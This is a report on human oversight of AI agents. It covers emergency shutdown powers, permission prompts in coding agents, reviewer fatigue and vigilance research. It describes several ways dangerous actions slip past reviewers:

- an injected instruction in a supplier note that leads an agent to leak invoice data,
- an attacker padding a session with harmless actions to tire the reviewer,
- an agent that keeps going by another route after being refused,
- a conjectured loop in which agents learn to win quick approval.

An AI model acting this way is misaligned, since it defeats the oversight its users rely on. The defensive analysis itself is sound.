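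Perez would keep the power but limit it. An emergency order should identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and lapse after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary. Those affected should get a prompt review. These limits would address much of the worry about abuse. Because a forgotten order would expire, the agency would have to keep paying attention for as long as the danger lasted.

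Legal power wouldn't have solved Hugging Face's problem in July, because an official with every power in the Lieu bill wouldn't have known whom to order until investigators traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents.

### The British refusal

In Britain the argument has centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would give ministers "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in a security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that members of the House of Lords made a similar call. On this view, the other half of the problem is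 British firms' reliance on foreign technology.

The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off," according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*. It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, found the decision understandable and thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from providers and the wider infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

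This argument is good for models that British users reach on foreign servers, but much weaker for an agent running in a British data centre, where staff can cut the power. Sobel's amendment targeted data centres. Shutting one down might not end a worldwide incident, but it could end that data centre's part in it. It would also disrupt the data centre's other customers, and somebody in government would still need to know which one to close.

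On 19 October the government tabled an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A power to inspect systems would help with the question of evidence, but it would not allow ministers to stop them.

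Ministers still opposed a broader law in December. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). That worry is plausible, since Britain lost access in June because of a decision taken in Washington. But the argument is about bargaining power, and it doesn't settle whether the state should be able to halt a dangerous system on its own territory.

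### When the human check is only nominal

Nearly all of these measures depend on somebody being able to tell when a stop is needed. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined forty-one policies that require human oversight of such systems. He argued in 2022 that people can't reliably provide that oversight. Worse, as Perez summarises the argument, the promise of a human check lends legitimacy to systems that would otherwise look unacceptable.

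A benefits agency might refuse to buy software that wrongly rejects one claim in ten if the software acted alone, but approve it because a caseworker will review every rejection. If she has two minutes for each and nearly always agrees with the software, most of the wrong rejections still go through, and the agency has bought a system it would have turned down without her review.

The caseworker may also take the blame. Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call a person in this position a "liability sponge," because she absorbs responsibility for a system she has little control over. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and brought no criminal case against Uber. The driver had not been watching the road, but the company had designed a job that consisted mostly of watching a car drive itself. Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that designers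 have an incentive to keep a human in the loop even when that person has no effective way to intervene.

Crootof and her colleagues still see uses for a human in the loop. A person can give someone a hearing, explain a decision or keep a service going when the software fails, and may do these things well even if she is poor at catching errors. They want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs the human is meant to do before requiring one, and then to regulate the whole arrangement around it. This is reasonable for a benefits office, but it helps less with an agent that is deleting files, because there the person's job is to catch errors.

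The AI Act instead tries to make the overseer better at the job. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. That would help the caseworker if it gave her fewer cases and a real right to disagree, but training alone won't give her more than two minutes. Perez points out that a stop needn't depend on a person at all. Sometimes the safest design is a machine that halts itself before calling anyone.

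Green's criticism also applies more strongly to overrides and confirmation requirements than to kill switches. The policies he studied mostly ask people to judge whether an algorithm's decision is right, as do overrides and confirmation requirements. Using a kill switch often doesn't require that judgment. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit it for public review, before they adopt a system. For an agent that asks permission before acting, this would mean testing whether people refuse dangerous requests.

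## Do people catch the dangerous action when asked to confirm it?

Coding agents are a good source of the evidence Green wants, because they ask people for permission all day. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 people saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command during ordinary work, and 910 approved it.

### What a coding agent asks about

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It now has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* compares.

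| Mode | What runs without asking | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file operations, including deletion, in the project folder | Other commands |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | Whether the plan should go ahead |
| Auto | Most actions, after an automatic check | A few cases, such as when the check keeps blocking the agent |
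| Don't ask | Actions the user approved beforehand; the rest fail | Nothing during the run |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | Almost nothing |

Users can add standing rules that allow particular actions, deny them or make the system ask first. A deny rule works in every mode. Anthropic warns that a limit stated only in conversation can get lost, as Summer Yue's did, and recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

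Allow rules are riskier because they match the text of a command, not its effect. A rule that allows "npm test" lets the agent run a project's tests. A rule that allows anything beginning with "python" permits almost everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere, yet it looks just as narrow.

Many people create "always allow" rules with one click. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user told it to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense shell script and offered to stop asking about "sed -i", the editing command inside it. Accepting would have let Codex use the same command on other files without asking. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that "always allow" clicks only widen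 an agent's authority. The products they studied had no principled way to narrow it again, so making the rules expire would help.

Wang and colleagues found prompts of this kind in 15 of 21 production systems in April 2026, but the products differ in which actions need confirmation. When Zhong and colleagues compared default settings, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent change files in the project without confirmation, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot required it. Cursor still allowed changes outside the project folder, while Gemini CLI and Copilot blocked them.

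To get a plan approved, the agent studies the task, writes down what it intends to do, and waits. The user can send it back to keep planning, or approve the plan and choose how closely to supervise the rest. If someone started the session with the bypass option available, one of the "yes" answers also turns off further prompts.

### The 1,053-tester experiment

For the test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also put the same commands through the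 classifier, the automatic check behind auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
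| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, testers refused six, or about one in twenty. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might have done better, but the experiment didn't test that.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people stop judging requests and approve them by habit as they accumulate, would produce such a drop. But fatigue may not explain all of it, because each tester saw only one planted command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been hastier from the start.

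### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests.

The same users reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible. But the two figures measure different things, because a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem or leaves something out. The 39% does show that users are willing to reject an agent's proposal when the question is about what they want.

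The settings files are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules like the "python" one above. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Many of these users never see the prompt meant to protect them. Some may be working on isolated machines, where Anthropic considers bypass mode appropriate, so the figures don't measure how many are taking a real risk.

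### How far the result carries

With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The test conditions are a bigger reason for doubt. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in a borrowed environment, and a developer whose own database is at stake may check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the dangerous commands were supposed to be obvious.

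Anthropic reported these results itself and was also arguing for fewer prompts. It sells Claude Code, and auto mode makes long unattended sessions practical. Subtler commands might have produced a smaller gap between people and the classifier. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but notes the 11% of commands that the classifier missed and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

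Some evidence comes from sessions of real work in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so those who stayed with manual approval may simply have been doing riskier work. Even so, in the manual-approval sessions where harm occurred, people were working on their own projects and the prompt had not prevented it.

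Working developers could easily catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the rate would have to be much higher for the prompt to be a dependable safeguard. If they caught four times as many as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half.

### When the prompt doesn't show the danger

People can miss a dangerous action because they don't check it, or because they can't recognize the danger from the prompt. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. They judged that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (a report could count in both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine even if the file contains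 harmful code. The study covers only problems that people chose to report, so it can't show how often either failure happens.

Better information can help with the second failure. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the user can also see that the file was made by copying the raw rows, which the user had said not to send.

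In one study, 80 volunteers each saw one of four prompt designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
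| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last design showed the user's original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and one sentence describing the combined effect, with links to the evidence. It didn't label the action as forbidden, so people still had to compare the effect with what the user had asked for.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it may also have helped, but with only 20 people per design, the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference between the last two designs was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. For harm that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two designs did equally badly, with 7 approvals out of 30 each. The fuller prompts also made people a little more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

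Even with the shortest prompt, Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, probably mostly because there were only twelve requests and half were harmful. Someone who has just caught a bad request is warier of the next one. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare, so their better prompt might lose much of its advantage by the three-hundredth request. In Anthropic's test, most people approved the dangerous action even though the danger was already shown on the screen.

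Even a well-written confirmation prompt wouldn't reveal some dangers. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a particular tool to fetch model files before running the tests, when the tool secretly steals data. The request would look like ordinary preparation to a person, and Willison doubts that auto mode could catch it either. He recommends keeping the agent away from data and tools that could cause harm, so that safety depends less on recognising a bad request.

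### Who reads the prompts

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about permissions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code wouldn't make up for careless approvals, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished program.

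Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did. But people who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change, were less likely to approve four of the types without close review, including destructive commands.

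For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after many similar requests.

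People do have rules of thumb for judging requests. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. Two thirds were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine.

These habits are sensible, and a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding task should trigger at least one of them, but nearly nine in ten of Anthropic's testers approved it. The testers were not the people surveyed, so the comparison is rough, but I expect people's survey answers to make them look more careful than they are. A rule such as "check deletions carefully" also works only if the person reads enough of the request to notice that it is a deletion.

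### Rules written in advance

If people judge badly when they're busy, they might do better by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. The task required eleven of the actions. The other seven went beyond it and included reading private messages, buying a lounge pass and publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

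One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The group that wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, 40%, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those with the automatic reviewer. Only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but it didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent on the rules.

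The main reason is that people mostly didn't decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and only 15 ran because of an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions with no downside, but 23 of the 35 people in the group chose "ask".

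It's less clear why these people then approved so much. They said yes to 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, against 40% in the group that judged everything. Part of that gap comes from who was answering, since anyone who chose "never" didn't see the prompt. But this can't explain why the group blocked less in total, even counting the automatic blocks. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that the vetting was already done, but Yan's experiment can't show whether it did.

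The automatic reviewer passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, as it should have, and people approved 46% of them. The stakes were low and imaginary, and some of the extra actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, were arguably helpful. Still, passing the right request to a person only helps if that person judges it well.

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because an instruction like "fix this bug" leaves out things that only the user knows. They also point out that none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That evidence soon became dated, because Claude Code made its automatic reviewer the default four months later. Their first argument still holds, but it is a better reason to ask people what they intend than to ask them to inspect commands.

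### Ten dangerous requests in 10,000

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. Both numbers are invented, but the rates in this table come from Anthropic's experiment.

| Who reviews the requests | Share of dangerous requests caught | Caught, out of ten | Approved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| People, after fifty or more prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
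| Classifier | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

A person answering 10,000 prompts will be in the situation described in the second row most of the time. At the 3% refusal rate that Anthropic reports for ordinary use, they would also refuse about 300 requests, almost all of them harmless. Many refusals would therefore be poor evidence that reviewers were catching dangerous actions.

The prompts also take a lot of time. Hossain's shortest prompt took a median of 16 seconds, so 10,000 of them would take about 44 hours, and 10,000 of the most effective prompt would take about 92. If a filter cut the requests to 100, a person could read the most effective prompt every time in under an hour. But the filter would have to pick the right 100, and the table leaves out the harmless requests that a classifier blocks by mistake.

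Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes a similar argument by comparing a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. The second guard's reviewer is tired and clicking by habit when the malicious request arrives, even though that guard looks stricter. Turan's results come from a model of fatigue, not from observing people, so they don't show at what point between five and 500 escalations a day reviewers start to miss dangerous requests.

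### Which requests deserve a human decision

Human review is most useful for actions that nobody can undo and questions that only the user can answer. Actions that can't be undone include sending confidential data, paying someone, publishing, changing who has access, and deleting files without a backup. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even in auto mode. Reviewing a plan is mostly a question for the user, who knows whether the agent has understood the job and can read one plan more carefully than the hundred commands that carry it out. But approving the plan shouldn't count as approving every later step, because the agent can depart from the plan or pick up a malicious instruction while carrying it out.

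Most changes to files need no advance approval if they're easy to reverse. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The user reviews the actual changes once, instead of guessing at them from a series of commands. This doesn't work for secrets, because reading a password can't be undone, so the system requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

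For the remaining requests, the prompt should show the user's restriction next to what the action would do. In the invoice case, it might quote "summary totals only" and then state that report.csv contains raw invoice rows, that approval would send it to the auditor, and that no one can get it back afterwards. If the harness can't determine where the file's contents came from, the prompt should state that too.

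It should also make clear what each answer covers. "Yes" should cover only this file, once, unless the person deliberately chooses something broader. "No" is ambiguous because it could refuse one action or rule out a whole approach. After one of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose which kind of "no" they mean, so that "don't send this file" and "don't send invoice data by any means" are separate answers.

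An organisation can check whether its reviewers are making real decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals, and planting faulty proposals, which the system blocks even if someone approves them. If a bank plants twenty bad payments and its staff approve seventeen, its agent is close to acting on its own, even if policy requires a person to approve every payment.

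## Why does human attention fade during oversight?

If the bank's staff approve seventeen of twenty planted payments, the count alone doesn't explain why. They may have been reviewing for too long, or have seen so few bad payments that they no longer expect one. They may trust the agent because it has been right so often, or have forgotten how to judge a payment themselves. Psychologists have studied these problems separately, and a fix for one may not help with another.

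### Watching for too long

During the Second World War, radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. *Workload Transition* describes them as extensively trained and obviously motivated, yet they missed more blips as a shift went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev explains in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a shift. In his "Clock Test", participants watched a six-inch pointer that moved in steps, like the hand of a clock, and reported the occasional double step.

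Performance was clearly worse after the first half hour. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. People get worse at detecting rare events as a monitoring task goes on. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, plots results from three laboratories where about thirty signals appeared each hour. In one, participants caught about 85% of the signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, they started at around 70% and finished just above 50%, one after 80 minutes and the other after two hours.

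Researchers still disagree about what gets worse. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (how well she can tell signals from everything else) from her criterion (how much evidence she wants before reporting one). If H is the share of signals she reports and F is the share of non-signals she reports by mistake, then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

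Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the standard normal curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts by reporting 84% of signals and 16% of non-signals, and an hour later reports 50% and 2.3%. Her sensitivity is 2 both times, so she can still tell signals from non-signals equally well. But her criterion has risen from 0 to 1, which means she has become more reluctant to report a signal.

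A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions, found that observers' sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from non-targets, usually fell over time. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that observers in most modern experiments make almost no false reports. Since the rate of false reports can't fall any further, observers who only become less willing to report a target appear to have lost sensitivity. When Thomson and colleagues added misleading items that drew more false reports, and compared only those items with the real targets, the loss disappeared. Other researchers have found lapses, periods when the observer stops paying attention. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some of the measured losses are artefacts, but not that all of them are.

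The dispute matters in practice because a reviewer who has become reluctant to refuse needs some reason to expect trouble, while one whose mind has wandered needs an interruption.

### Looking for something rare

In Mackworth's test, anyone who looked away could miss the signal for good, but an approval prompt stays on the screen until the person answers. In this respect it is closer to medical screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that experts there examine an image for as long as they choose. People still miss rare things under these conditions. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

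Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from missing rare problems. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare shifted people's criterion by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Users of coding agents get similar feedback, since a harmless command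 usually works after they approve it, so they may be learning from experience to approve commands.

Most of these experiments used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and dangerous requests from an agent may well be much rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from a game in which players had to find illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may exist because players had hardly ever seen the rarest items and didn't know what they looked like, but human overseers would also be unfamiliar with dangerous requests.

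Part of the problem may be motor habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep giving the same answer can get used to pressing the key before they have finished looking. Giving users a few seconds to take back a "yes" might catch such mistakes.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Even a rested person who expects trouble may rely on a machine to detect it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for the others.

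After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This suggests that complacency depends heavily on having something else to do. That is a problem for overseeing AI agents, because people mostly delegate work to agents so they can do something else.

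A closely related problem is automation bias, which leads people to follow a machine's bad advice and to overlook problems it didn't flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that it affects both experts and beginners, whether they work alone or in teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. That is a bad sign for laws like the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on training the people who oversee a system.

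### Losing the skill to judge

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes a slower decline. As an automated system does more, its operators get less practice and lose situation awareness, the psychologists' term for knowing what is going on at any given moment, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them, or in their words that "oversight degrades the overseer." The argument has four steps:

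1. People who delegate work to an agent spend less time looking for evidence, considering alternatives and doing the task themselves.
2. Their skills fade, and they fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.
3. They approve more quickly and with less thought, and the developer's training process counts each approval as a success.
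4. The agent learns to produce whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and this makes careful review even less likely.

Some evidence supports the first two steps, though much of it comes from related tasks rather than from supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, and developers' complaints that supervising agents is mind-numbing. The shortcuts don't show that a skill has declined, because developers may have taken them from the start. A convincing study would test the same reviewers before and after some months of working with agents.

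The last two steps are conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and support it with related findings, such as users' preference for models that flatter them. The loop is plausible because no developer would need to intend it. Training would only have to reward any approval when the developer wanted careful approval.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to think supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

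### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has some evidence that people change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so the drop in manual approval doesn't necessarily mean that their attention faded. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work overall and intervening when something goes wrong.

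The extra interruptions are evidence against the idea that people stop paying attention, but weaker evidence that they would catch a dangerous action. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

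Watching from a distance may also suit software better than other work, because developers can test code by running it. Anthropic expects the shift to this kind of oversight to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

Most of these turns are too short for a vigilance decrement, with a median of about 45 seconds. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, well past when Mackworth's participants had begun to miss signals. People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds.

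### The cost of a needless question

Turning off prompts can even be sensible if the prompts use up attention that a dangerous request will need later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* turns this idea into a model. A guard scores each of an agent's actions for risk and escalates those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

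r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous request among the first C. After that, each request, whether or not it was worth asking about, lowers the chance of catching a dangerous one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60% chance at the 45th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through either because the guard escalates too little or because it escalates so much that the tired reviewer misses them. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

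| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by submitting many harmless actions before a malicious one. Suppose the guard escalates 88% of routine actions and the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests. Fifty harmless actions then produce 44 requests, 19 over capacity, and the malicious action has about a 40% chance of getting through. If the guard escalated only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer would stay within capacity for roughly the first hundred.

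Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and the finding that escalating everything is worse than escalating somewhat less follows from that choice. The reviewer in the model starts out perfect, never recovers after a rest, and isn't affected by how rare the dangerous actions are. The exact percentages are therefore not a sound basis for choosing settings. The model is still useful for showing that, if reviewers do tire, a guard's false alarms reduce safety as well as take up time. In Anthropic's 1,053-person experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is consistent with reviewers tiring.

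### Which remedies work?

Asking fewer questions has the strongest case because it helps with two of the causes at once. It reduces the reviewer's load and makes dangerous requests less rare among those that remain. If a filter cut 10,000 requests to 100 and kept nine of the ten dangerous ones, the share of dangerous requests would rise from one in a thousand to nine in a hundred. Research on rare targets suggests that this increase could matter as much as the time saved. But no one would review the tenth dangerous request, and a filter that performs steadily for months might produce the same complacency as the constant system in the flight simulation.

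Breaks have the strongest evidence as a remedy for fatigue. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. *The vigilance decrement* also describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Shorter shifts should work for the same reason. Breaks and shorter shifts probably won't help much with rare targets, because a rested reviewer still has little reason to expect one.

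Most remedies have failed to stop people from missing rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several of these failures in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Their own method, planting known targets among the real ones, helped, but mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones.

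Rotation could mean moving reviewers between different jobs, or between doing a task with the agent and doing it alone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both. Doing the task alone should preserve skill, and it addresses Bainbridge's problem more directly than a break does. Adaptive automation applies the same idea in aviation by shifting control between the pilot and the machine during a flight. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while limiting its drawbacks. Rotation is a reasonable proposal for people supervising AI agents, but it still needs testing.

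A second reviewer adds less than an independent check would. Both reviewers see the same long run of harmless requests, so both are likely to become reluctant to flag a request, and each may rely on the other. Experiments on this have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes one in which two people searching together were no better at finding rare targets, while Becker and colleagues cite another in which a second reader reduced misses. A second reviewer who works separately and doesn't see the first one's answer is probably worth adding for a large payment, but not for every shell command.

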